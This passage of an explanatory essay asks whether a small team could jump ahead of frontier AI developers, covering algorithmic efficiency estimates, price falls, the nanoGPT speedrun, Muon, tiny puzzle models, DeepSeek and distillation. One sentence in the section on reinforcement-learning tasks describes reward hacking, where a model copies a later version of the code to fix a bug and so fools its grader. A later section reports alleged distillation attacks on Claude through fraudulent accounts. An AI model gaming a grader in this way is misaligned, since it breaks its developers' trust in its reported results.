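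At 1.57-fold a year, a 500-fold gain equals 13.8 years of progress. But that rate includes gains from better text, which isn't a better learning algorithm. For the recipes alone the rate was 1.24-fold a year, so the same gain equals 29 years. Patel and Han stress that these rates are low estimates, because their runs were too small to benefit from ideas that help at larger scales. They think the main achievement of model research was to make very large training runs possible, by stopping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory.

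At the other extreme, Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. This estimate covers all of training, including the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. Ho finds it hard to reconcile with how little the designs have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which at tenfold a year implies a million-fold gain in efficiency, yet they are recognisably the same kind of network. Ho suspects that better data and larger scale explain much of the gain.

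All these rates leave out the growth of compute itself. The last column of the table includes it, at fivefold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What it describes | 500-fold gain in years of algorithmic progress | 500-fold gain in years of effective compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess for all training | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 3-fold | Language models up to 2023 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
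| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| 1.57-fold | Recipes and text, small models | 13.8 | 3.0 |
| 1.24-fold | Recipes only, small models | 28.9 | 3.4 |

The estimates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of ten, but the times in the last column all fall between one and a half and three and a half years because they depend mostly on the growth of compute. A frontier developer that found a 500-fold improvement and could use all of it would be about that far ahead of its rivals. A small team with the same improvement would only match a model from July 2025.

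The transformer looks modest on this scale. According to Ho and colleagues, compute was then doubling about every six months, or growing fourfold a year. Algorithms contributed another threefold a year, so effective compute was growing twelvefold a year. A 7.2-fold gain equaled ten months of that growth, and a 77-fold gain equaled 21 months.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, all built in the same way. Compared with LSTMs, the method seems to get 63% more efficient every year, because the advantage of transformers grows with size. Compared with ordinary transformers, it is twice as efficient at every size, so the rate of progress is zero. A chart that shows algorithms improving steadily may therefore reflect one old idea run on more and more chips. Such a chart is weak evidence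 that new ideas arrive steadily, and forecasters can't use it to rule out a large jump from a single idea.

### What falling prices show

Prices have fallen faster than any of these measures of efficiency has improved. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall.

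That is more than the 500-fold gain a small team needs, but it doesn't mean that a single idea produced a gain that large. The price is for answering questions with a finished model, and doesn't directly measure the compute needed to train it. Chips also got cheaper over the period, and companies cut their margins. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that score and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium, which competition then removes. One reader adds that investors are paying for some of the discount, since AI companies have been running at a loss.

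Gundlach and other researchers tried to separate these causes in *The Price of Progress* (2025). They looked only at open models, where competition leaves little room for a premium, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining gain was about threefold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), and it still combines every improvement anyone made.

Part of the fall may also come from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a Google language model called BERT for 3% of its training compute. This single, simple idea cut training compute more than 30-fold, and a small team can use it. But somebody must first train the stronger model, so distillation helps a team match existing abilities with less compute rather than exceed them, as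 a sudden jump would require.

Prices do show how quickly an advantage wears off. If a new idea let a team offer some ability at a tenth of the going price, and prices kept falling 13-fold a year, everyone else would match that price in less than 11 months.

### Jumps in other technologies

AI has a short history, so the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in older technologies. Grace (2020) reports that, across 37 trends, ten events clearly contributed more than a century of progress at once. Another five contributed between ten and a hundred years.

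The 15 large jumps came from 37 trends that the researchers chose because they thought those trends might contain jumps. AI Impacts (2015) says the result is therefore at most a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey, covers 50 technologies, 12 of which had what its author considered big jumps. The author guessed that about four would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, and thought even that might be too high. A reasonable starting estimate is that fewer than one technology in ten has had a large jump.

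In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts applied its findings to AI. It judged a large jump unlikely on the historical record alone, and found the arguments that AGI is different from other technologies "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

These cases are hard to apply to AI because AI is already progressing so fast. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, ten years of progress is a factor of about 6 × 10¹¹. No known idea has produced a gain close to that, and even a 352-fold gain from the transformer would fall far short. Yet an idea worth two years of progress could decide a race between companies that are a few months apart. Whether history counts against a sudden jump therefore depends on whether the concern is a ten-year leap or a decisive lead over competitors.

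The size of a jump also depends on its cause. Nuclear weapons, Christiano's main exception, were far more powerful than earlier bombs because they released energy from a different source, and no amount of work on chemical explosives would have gradually closed the gap. The transformer did the same job as the LSTM but better, and its lead widened as people bought more chips. To produce a jump measured in decades, an AI idea would have to be more like nuclear weapons than like the transformer.

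### Pass marks and new abilities

Smooth progress can look sudden if people measure it with a pass mark. On a 100-question exam that requires 70 correct answers, a model that gets each question right 60% of the time will pass about one attempt in 40. At 80%, it will pass 99 times out of 100. Its accuracy rose by a third, but the change would look like a sudden new ability to anyone who recorded only passes and failures.

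Steady improvement can also produce a jump in success on long tasks, even when no one is grading them. If a task takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model with an 8% chance of error at each step will finish about 1.5% of the time. Halving the error rate three times, to 4%, 2% and then 1%, raises the success rate to 13%, 36% and then 61%.

A system's usefulness can jump as abruptly as its scores, since an employer may have no use for it until it finishes most jobs. So a fairly small idea could make a system much more useful if it came just before a threshold. But this helps whoever is already close to the threshold. A team with a 500-fold handicap would usually cross it after its rivals, so its sudden success would not surprise anyone else.

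A new kind of ability is harder to track, because the measures of progress cover abilities that older systems already have. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text. A system that could learn a new job by practising it might predict Wikipedia articles no better than existing models, so it wouldn't show up in their trend. AI Impacts likewise excludes from its count cases in which a measure first rises from zero.

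Reasoning models are the closest recent example of a large jump from a single idea. Developers train them to write out many intermediate steps before they answer. In Ho's table of estimates, the early ones improved on science and mathematics tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have produced. However, they use more compute to run, so part of the gain comes from shifting compute from training to use.

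Reasoning models had a larger effect on the rate of progress. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index of general capability has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Over two years, that difference adds up to 16 points, which would take models without reasoning about 2.7 years to gain. A single idea can therefore put its users years ahead without causing a sudden jump, and competitors have time to notice and copy it.

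Byrnes's brain-like learner would be a more extreme case, since Byrnes expects it to do things that language models can't do at any size. Past rates of improvement in language models don't support that expectation, but they are also poor evidence against it, because they measure how fast one kind of system has been getting better at the things it already does. To spot such a system early, researchers would need tests on which every current model scores zero, and would have to keep giving those tests to small systems that do badly on everything else.

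## What have small teams achieved, and what did they borrow?

Small teams have made some important advances in AI with very little hardware, but they relied on data, software or finished models that larger groups had paid for. The systems they trained themselves either did one kind of task or were years behind the best. No small team is publicly known to have trained a model from scratch that matched frontier developers' models across a wide range of tasks.

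### AlexNet

AlexNet, an image-recognition network, is the best precedent for a small team causing a sudden jump. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered it in a yearly contest to name the objects in photographs. They had trained its 60 million weights on two gaming graphics cards in five to six days. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning error rate had fallen by 2.4 percentage points the year before, so at that pace AlexNet's improvement would have taken more than four years.

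The basic design, the convolutional network, dated from the 1980s. The team made it much larger, wrote fast code to split it between the two cards, and added recent techniques such as dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it can't simply memorise the pictures. The 1.2 million labelled training photographs came from ImageNet, a collection Fei-Fei Li's group built by paying tens of thousands of online workers to sort images. NVIDIA supplied the cards and the tools for programming them.

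Other researchers had the same photographs and could buy the same gaming cards, so the team's advantage was knowing how to use them. But at the time, nobody used much more than two such cards' worth of computing power to train a neural network, so the three researchers faced nothing like today's 500-fold compute gap. Google bought their company within months.

### The nanoGPT contest

Cheap experiments still produce ideas that large companies use. Since 2024 the researcher Keller Jordan has run an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's guide, contestants use eight H100 GPUs and a fixed stream of web text. Their model must reach a loss of 3.28, meaning it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27. The target comes from the loss reached by Karpathy's reproduction of the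 smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights.

Karpathy's code took 45 minutes in May 2024. Contestants, mostly working alone or in groups of two or three, cut the time to less than three minutes by January 2025. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reports a record of 6.7 seconds, set in October 2026. At nanochat's rental price, the cost of a run has fallen from about $18 to less than five cents.

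Most of the early gain came from learning more from each piece of text. By early 2025 the winning method needed 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion. This 14-fold reduction accounts for nearly all of the 15-fold speedup. Contestants had updated the network's design and added shortcuts between its layers. Later gains came more from engineering, such as calculating with 8-bit numbers, merging several steps into one chip-level routine, and sending data between chips while they were still calculating. Between January 2025 and the last two records, only three changes shortened the run by more than 5%. Many of the 2025 improvements had appeared only in the contest's code, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, so the contestants were not just applying other people's papers.

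Then Brunborg, working alone, cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 with one idea. The machine's ordinary processors had been mostly idle, so Brunborg used them to build a lookup table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model gets the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages that occur only one to five times in that text, such as a speech from *The Merchant of Venice*, the loss falls from between 3.4 and 4.6 to less than 0.2. The probability the model assigns to the right token therefore rises from a few per cent to more than 80%.

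This change equaled about two years of progress at the contest's pace since January 2025. One person caused a real discontinuity, but on a very narrow measure. The table helps a small model predict text that was not in its training data or that it has not retained. A frontier model is trained on trillions of tokens and retains far more of them, so the same table would probably help it much less.

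The contest's guide includes one test of whether its methods work on larger models. Contestants used the October 2024 version, which was about 3.5 times as fast as Karpathy's code, to train a model with 1.5 billion weights. The model matched the full-sized GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233. Karpathy's method cost $576, about 2.5 times as much, so some of the advantage disappeared in a model 12 times as big, although speed and cost aren't quite the same measure.

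### Muon, from eight chips to the frontier

The contest's most influential product is Muon, an optimiser, which is the rule that decides how to adjust the weights after each batch of training text. PyPI, the public index of Python software, credits seven people with Muon. Muon's central function is about 15 lines of code.

The planned adjustments to a layer's weights form a matrix, or grid of numbers, in which a few strong patterns usually drown out the rest. Muon evens out the patterns, so that the weak ones change the network about as much as the strong ones. In mathematical terms, one can write the matrix as *USV*ᵀ, where *S* lists the strength of each pattern, and Muon replaces it with something close to *UV*ᵀ, in which every strength is 1. Finding *U* and *V* exactly would take too long. Muon instead scales the matrix down and puts it through a short calculation five times, each of which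 changes a pattern's strength *s* to

3.4445*s* − 4.7750*s*³ + 2.0315*s*⁵

After five rounds, strengths of 0.1 and 0.5 become about 0.71 and 0.77. Jordan's group found that falling short of 1 hardly mattered. In the contest, training with the usual optimiser, Adam, took about 1.5 times as much text as training with Muon to reach the same performance. Muon added less than 2% to the running time and cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9.

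Muon's inventors borrowed a good deal. Muon is closely related to Shampoo, an optimiser from 2018. The idea of replacing the exact calculation with a fast approximate one came from a draft by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, who are both among Muon's seven authors. Jordan's group worked out the details by racing to train an even smaller image-recognition network.

Large developers adopted Muon quickly. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), it was used to train most of the weights in the open frontier mixture-of-experts models that were released since 2025 and have published recipes, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Moonshot first had to adapt it. PyTorch now includes Muon, and its documentation offers Moonshot's rule for setting the size of each adjustment as an alternative to Jordan's, so that developers can keep the settings they tuned for the older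 optimiser.

Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 20 million times as much compute as an early-2025 contest run. Muon still works at that scale, so a few people with eight chips can find a method that is useful at the frontier, even though small experiments can mislead. But the gain from Muon is modest, and because its inventors published it, it didn't move them any closer to DeepSeek or Moonshot.

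A small team can now hand some of this searching to AI agents. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes giving two agents, based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, two weeks on a version of the contest in which only the optimiser and a few settings may change. They did about 10,000 runs and used 14,000 hours on H200 chips, which would cost about $42,000 at $3 an hour. The better agent needed 2,930 training steps, 2% fewer than the best human entry at 2,990. The agents were good at tuning and combining published methods, but when Prime Intellect required them to invent something new, neither improved on the starting point. Stronger models have come out since May, including the one that found the Jacobian counterexample, so this may no longer be true.

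### Tiny networks that solve puzzles

In 2025 two very small networks seemed to outperform large language models at reasoning. Both were tested on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

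*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) comes from Sapient, a research company in Singapore. The model (HRM) has 27 million weights, and Sapient trained it on about 1,000 examples. Its design, which Sapient compares to the brain's, combines a slow module for planning with a fast one for details. Sapient presented it as an alternative to the way language models reason and a step towards general-purpose computation. Someone looking for Byrnes's missing algorithm would hope to see a claim like this, and posts about it got more than four million views.

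ARC Prize, which runs the test, then examined the model in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. Sapient had reported that HRM scored 41% on the public puzzles. On hidden puzzles it scored 32%, in a run that took nine hours and cost $148.50, including training. ARC Prize considered this impressive for such a small model. On the harder second version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%.

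To find out which parts were responsible, ARC Prize changed them one at a time. Replacing the two brain-like modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about five percentage points, even though nobody had tuned the transformer. The score depended much more on a part the paper hardly discussed, in which HRM feeds its answer back into itself and tries to improve it. A single round of revision raised the score by 13 points, and using eight passes instead of one doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from revising during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes did more than 15 points better even when it had only one pass to answer.

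The training data also made the result look more general than it was. Sapient trained HRM on 960 puzzles, including the 400 it would test the model on. The model saw only the worked examples for those 400, not the final answers, so this wasn't cheating. When ARC Prize trained HRM on those 400 alone, the model still scored 31%. It was mostly learning each test puzzle separately, with little help from other puzzles. HRM also identifies each puzzle by a code number, so it can't attempt one whose number it didn't see in training.

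In *Less is More* (2025), Jolicoeur-Martineau, working at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, got better results with a smaller model. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces the two modules with one two-layer network of 7 million weights. It holds the puzzle, a draft answer and a set of working notes. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this up to 16 times. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, ahead of DeepSeek R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The single-author paper won ARC Prize's first prize for papers that year.

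A network with 7 million weights takes more computation to run than its size suggests, because it uses the same weights repeatedly and usually solves many rotated and recoloured copies of each puzzle, then takes a vote among the answers. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) cautions that the computation needed to run a model doesn't shrink in proportion to its number of weights. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) attributes part of TRM's score to the voting.

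Both models solve Sudoku, mazes and grid puzzles, but they can't hold a conversation, write code or use anything they haven't trained on. A language model that scores lower on ARC-AGI can do all of these. Researchers have kept improving the tiny models, and *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) still treats them as puzzle solvers.

Large models have since overtaken them even at the puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from March, describes the best scores on ARC-AGI-1 as close to human level. Average online workers solve about 77% of that version's public test puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, the best commercial model scored 37.6% as of December 2025, according to a news summary, *ARC Prize 2025* (2025). A start-up called Poetiq scored 54%, but its system refined answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The survey reports 13% on the newest version, ARC-AGI-3. These scores all predate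 the current generation of models, so the best are probably higher now.

### What DeepSeek's figures leave out

DeepSeek is the example people most often give of a small group catching up cheaply. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, was competitive with the best American chatbots. R1, a reasoning model built on V3 and released a month later, did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on competition mathematics. According to DeepSeek's report on V3, training took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At $2 per GPU hour, that cost $5.6 million.

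This is the price of renting chips for the final run. It excludes salaries and, according to DeepSeek's report, earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips at once, which would have cost about $50 million to buy if each cost $25,000. Training R1 from the finished V3 cost another $294,000, according to DeepSeek's 2025 paper in *Nature*.

The experiments must have been expensive. By the usual approximation, DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Barnett estimates that the experiments for one of its ideas, multi-head latent attention, used about 5% as much. If final runs made up 9.6% to 12.3% of DeepSeek's research computing budget, as they did for OpenAI and Z.ai, developing V3 cost $45 million to $58 million in computing.

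DeepSeek is also too large and too well funded to count as a small team. The V3 report lists about 200 contributors. DeepSeek belongs to the people behind High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had built a cluster of 10,000 A100 chips before V3 existed. So DeepSeek shows that a well-funded company with good engineers can catch up for much less than OpenAI spends, but even its final training run would have used up a small team's whole budget.

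### A reasoning model for about $20

R1's training cost about 5% as much as V3's because V3 already had most of the abilities R1 needed. In January 2025, ten researchers at Stanford, the University of Washington and other institutions took this approach much further with a model called s1. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it on 1,000 questions with worked solutions. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost around $20 at nanochat's price per chip-hour.

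The resulting model scored 57% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, while OpenAI's o1-preview scored 45%. The full version of o1 scored much higher than both. The team's main new idea was a way to make the model reason for longer. Whenever the model was about to stop early, their program added the word "Wait", and the model often went back and found a mistake. This raised the score from 50% to 57%, or two more correct answers on the 30-question exam.

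Almost everything else came from larger organisations. Google's Gemini wrote the worked solutions, so s1 is a case of distillation. Alibaba trained the model that s1 started from, using about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual approximation. That much compute would cost almost $9 million at nanochat's price. The team also trained on all 59,000 questions they had collected and gained little, which suggests that the 1,000 examples mostly taught the model to use abilities it already had.

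### A general model from scratch in 2026

*Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) shows how far one person got without starting from somebody else's finished model. Vergnes wrote the code in the evenings, tested it on a gaming card, and trained a model with 3.8 billion weights in 43 hours on eight rented B200 chips. The model scored 0.384 on CORE, which combines 22 tests of language and knowledge, compared with 0.257 for GPT-2 and 0.310 for a nanochat model that cost about the same.

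Vergnes also built on public work, following nanochat, which had borrowed from the nanoGPT contest. With this help, one person can now beat OpenAI's best model of 2019 for $998. But the training took only about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and Grok 4's took more than 300,000 times as much.

Vergnes's computing also cost much less than nanochat's, at about $0.66 million per 10²⁴ FLOP compared with $2.5 million. If a larger run were as efficient, $3 million would buy about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the compute gap to Grok 4 would shrink from 500-fold to about 110-fold. But frontier developers can buy the same chips, so the lower price doesn't help a small team compete with the models those developers are training now.

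### How much the past cases prove

| Case | People | Final run | What larger groups supplied | What the system could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 3 | Two gaming cards, 5–6 days | Labelled photographs | Name objects in photographs |
| nanoGPT record, 2026 | 1 | Eight H100s, 6.7 seconds (about 5 cents) | GPT-2's design, web text | Predict text like a small model from 2019 |
| HRM, 2025 | A company's research team | $148.50 in ARC Prize's test | Puzzles, the transformer | Solve puzzles |
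| s1, 2025 | 10 | 16 H100s, 26 minutes (about $20) | A finished model, worked solutions | Much of what Qwen could do, with better mathematics |
| Vergnes's model, 2026 | 1 | Eight B200s, 43 hours ($998) | Published methods, the transformer | A bit of everything, somewhat better than GPT-2 |

The teams' own ideas were short. Muon's core takes 15 lines, HRM's most useful part is a loop, and s1's trick is a single word. This gives some support to the view that important ideas fit in little code. But each idea made a larger body of existing work more useful, and the amount of borrowed work largely determined how general the result was. Only s1 and Poetiq came close to the frontier, by starting from models that large companies had trained.

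A team that found the core of general intelligence could also borrow PyTorch, public text and open models. Its rivals can use them too, so its entire lead would have to come from the new idea.

These cases can't rule out a first exception. AlexNet itself was an exception to what most researchers in its field expected. The cases are also all well-known successes, and nobody has counted the attempts that failed. Suppose that 1,000 small groups try something radical every year and that each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of finding the core. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 10% a year, which is high enough to take seriously, but there is still a 37% chance that they all fail for ten years in a row. Someone who at first thought this scenario was as likely as one in which small groups have no chance should still give it a probability of about 27% after ten years of failure.

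Byrnes could also object that nearly all these teams were improving existing kinds of network, so their record is weak evidence about what a team with a different kind of algorithm could do. HRM is the closest thing to a test of that, because Sapient claimed to have a new approach inspired by the brain. If HRM's brain-like modules had been part of the missing core, replacing them with an ordinary transformer should have made the results much worse, but it made only a small difference.

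## Are data and know-how barriers of their own?

Besides chips, a team using today's methods needs text, worked examples and practice tasks to train on, and engineers who can keep a large training run going. Public data and published training recipes have lowered both barriers a good deal since 2022. A system that learned as efficiently as a child would need far less data, but its inventors would have no existing recipe to follow.

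### What developers pay for

Developers usually train a language model in three stages. During pretraining, it learns language and general knowledge from a huge amount of text. Next, it learns to answer questions and follow instructions by imitating worked examples written by people or other models. Finally, in reinforcement learning, it practises tasks that a program can grade.

A small team can get enough text for free. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is a public account of how the AI company Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. Two public collections supplied 5.1 trillion tokens of English web text. By Karpathy's rule of 20 tokens per weight, a team with 10²⁴ FLOP would train a model with about 90 billion weights on 1.8 trillion tokens, roughly a third of that text.

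Choosing the text takes more work. Scientific papers, for example, can make small models worse, even though they seem like ideal material. Hugging Face tested five mixtures of its two web collections, using 100 billion tokens each time, and chose equal parts. Those five runs would cost about $22,000 at nanochat's price per FLOP. The result is now public, so other teams don't have to repeat the runs.

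Even a small number of worked examples can matter. When Hugging Face tuned an earlier model on a science-heavy collection, the model answered greetings such as "How are you?" with equations. The company fixed this by creating a set of everyday conversations. Its first tuning experiments with SmolLM3 included about 2,300 of them.

Tasks for reinforcement learning cost much more. Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at AI developers and the start-ups that supply them. The model works in an environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. A task might be to make a table of revenue by region, which a grader compares with a correct one. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in its successful attempts.

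The tasks have to be difficult but not too difficult. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. Developers therefore want a success rate of at least 2% or 3%. At 2%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. The grader also has to be hard to fool. A model asked to fix a bug in a real project may instead find a later version of the code and copy the fix.

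| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex coding task | $20,000 |
| A copy of a website to practise on | $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| Computing to train on one task | $2,400 |

A small team's whole $3 million would buy about 880 tasks at $1,000 each, plus the computing to train on them. Frontier developers buy far more. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025, according to a press report that Barber and Denain cite. Spent entirely on tasks, that would buy between 500,000 and 5 million. Demand has kept growing. In February 2026 a manager at Scale AI, which supplies training data to DeepMind, Meta and Apple, told Kantrowitz (2026) that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning.

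Even these sums are small beside the cost of computing. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI expected to spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026. So a developer that can pay for the chips can usually pay for the data too. But someone still has to supervise the work. One start-up founder told Barber and Denain that it isn't hard to find experts to write tasks, but it is hard to manage them and check their work. Someone has to make sure, for example, that the experts aren't getting a chatbot to write the tasks. A team of a dozen people would have little time for that supervision.

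### Would a child-like learner need all this?

If Byrnes is right, developers need so many tasks only because their models lack the core. A system with the core might learn to make a table of revenue by region from one demonstration, as a new employee can, in which case its inventors wouldn't need the market in practice tasks.

Children learn language from far fewer words than large language models do. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that a child in a talkative home hears up to a million words a month, or about 60 million by the age of five. A literate 20-year-old has heard or read at most about 400 million words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro learned from 33 trillion tokens, about 80,000 times as many, though the real ratio is a bit lower because tokens are slightly shorter than words. A child in a home with little conversation may hear only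 6 million words by age five and can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

All the words in a 20-year-old's life would fit in about 2.5 gigabytes of plain text. But children have more than words to learn from, and Frank considers three explanations for how they learn from so little text. Evolution may have given them useful expectations about objects and people. They also see and touch the things that people talk about. And much of what they hear comes in conversations where they can respond and adults simplify their speech.

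These explanations have different consequences for a small team. If evolution supplies the advantage, the team needs less data but has to find a more complicated program. If the senses supply it, the team needs video and perhaps a robot, though vision can't be essential, since people born blind do about as well as others at most intellectual work. If conversation supplies it, the system needs a conversation partner, and a language model could fill that role cheaply and at any speed.

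Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, tested what existing networks learn from the amount of language a child hears. They trained several small models on transcripts of video recordings from the daily lives of children aged 6 to 36 months in 20 English-speaking families, then tested whether the models could tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one. A GPT-2 model trained on one family's speech, 142,000 tokens on average, was right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Trained on all the families' speech, 2.8 million tokens, it was right 67% of the time, but it still did no better than guessing on a test of basic knowledge about the world.

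The models had a harder task than a child does, because even the combined transcripts contain only about three months of speech at Frank's highest rate, and the models couldn't see what anyone was talking about. Feng and colleagues also trained models on up to 200 million words of simple dialogue between children and adults, written by GPT-4. Extra data of this kind helped more on tests of meaning and world knowledge. So today's methods need large amounts of data, but the results don't show how much a different algorithm would need, and children's learning shows that less can be enough.

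A system that learned only what a child experiences would also have only a child's abilities, or eventually those of a 20-year-old with no profession. To do the work of engineers or doctors, it would need years of further study. The team could supply much of that material in books, but some of the knowledge is picked up at work and never written down. This is one reason AI developers pay for replicas of office software to train their models on. A data-efficient learner could get this knowledge by doing the job, but only if somebody gave it the work.

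### Learning from a stronger model

A team that can't afford to make its own examples can get them by distillation. In outline, this takes four steps:

1. The team writes prompts that cover the ability it wants.
2. It sends them to a stronger model and saves the answers, including the reasoning if it can get it.
3. It removes bad answers, for example by running any code they contain.
4. It trains its own model to reproduce the remaining answers, one token at a time.

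The stronger model can also write tasks for reinforcement learning or grade the weaker model's attempts. Companies routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but using it on a competitor's model is disputed.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of doing so through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which held more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

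Anthropic isn't neutral, since it competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling them chips. It argues that their rapid progress depends in significant part on abilities taken from American models, but it doesn't say how much the exchanges improved any particular model. Fortune (2026) also raised the question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins.

Distillation on this scale may not be expensive. If answers averaged 2,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, 13 million answers would cost about $390,000, and DeepSeek's 150,000 would cost about $4,500. A small team could afford either, although using the answers to train a competing model would break Anthropic's rules.

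Distillation is much less useful for getting ahead than for catching up, because the leader has no better model to distill from. Hugging Face notes that DeepSeek faced this problem when it wanted a model that could reason at length. It trained one version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without worked examples. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers behind the frontier tend to prefer worked examples, partly because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

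A student model can still end up better than the teacher model whose answers it was trained on. If the teacher solves a hard problem in only 2% of its attempts, a team can give it the problem about 50 times, keep the one correct answer and train the student on that. The student may then solve such problems more reliably than the teacher. But the team needs a way to recognise the correct answer, and it can't collect correct answers to problems that the teacher never solves.

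The inventors of a new learning algorithm could use distillation differently. They could train their system on a language model's outputs to give it facts and ordinary skills, and the system could then improve further by practising on its own. This would answer part of Hanson's objection that a better design still needs other people's accumulated content. A sudden jump would have to come from what the system learned after distillation.

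### Unwritten skill in nuclear weapons

Know-how is harder to borrow than data because experts can't write all of it down. People learn the rest, called tacit knowledge, by practice or by working with someone who already has the skill, as when they learn to ride a bicycle. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that tacit knowledge is crucial even in building nuclear weapons. They thought that if every designer retired without training a successor, a later generation would have to partly reinvent the weapons.

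Mackenzie and Spinardi drew their evidence from the history of the bomb and from interviews with designers. In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

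Copying wasn't quick either. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, but they took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Missing skills explain only part of the delay, because the Soviets also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by the war. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

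By the 1990s, American nuclear weapon designers had programs of up to a million lines to calculate what a weapon would do. They still told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the programs couldn't replace human judgement, and only a few dozen people in the country had the full range of experience. The two sociologists didn't rule out that someone willing to take short cuts could build a crude weapon fairly quickly.

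An American experiment seems at first to contradict them. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from public sources alone. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn later left. None had designed a weapon before. According to the National Security Archive (2025), they finished after about three person-years of work, and an experienced designer told them that their weapon would have been about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The historian Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, summarises the official finding that essentially no secrets were left in weapons design.

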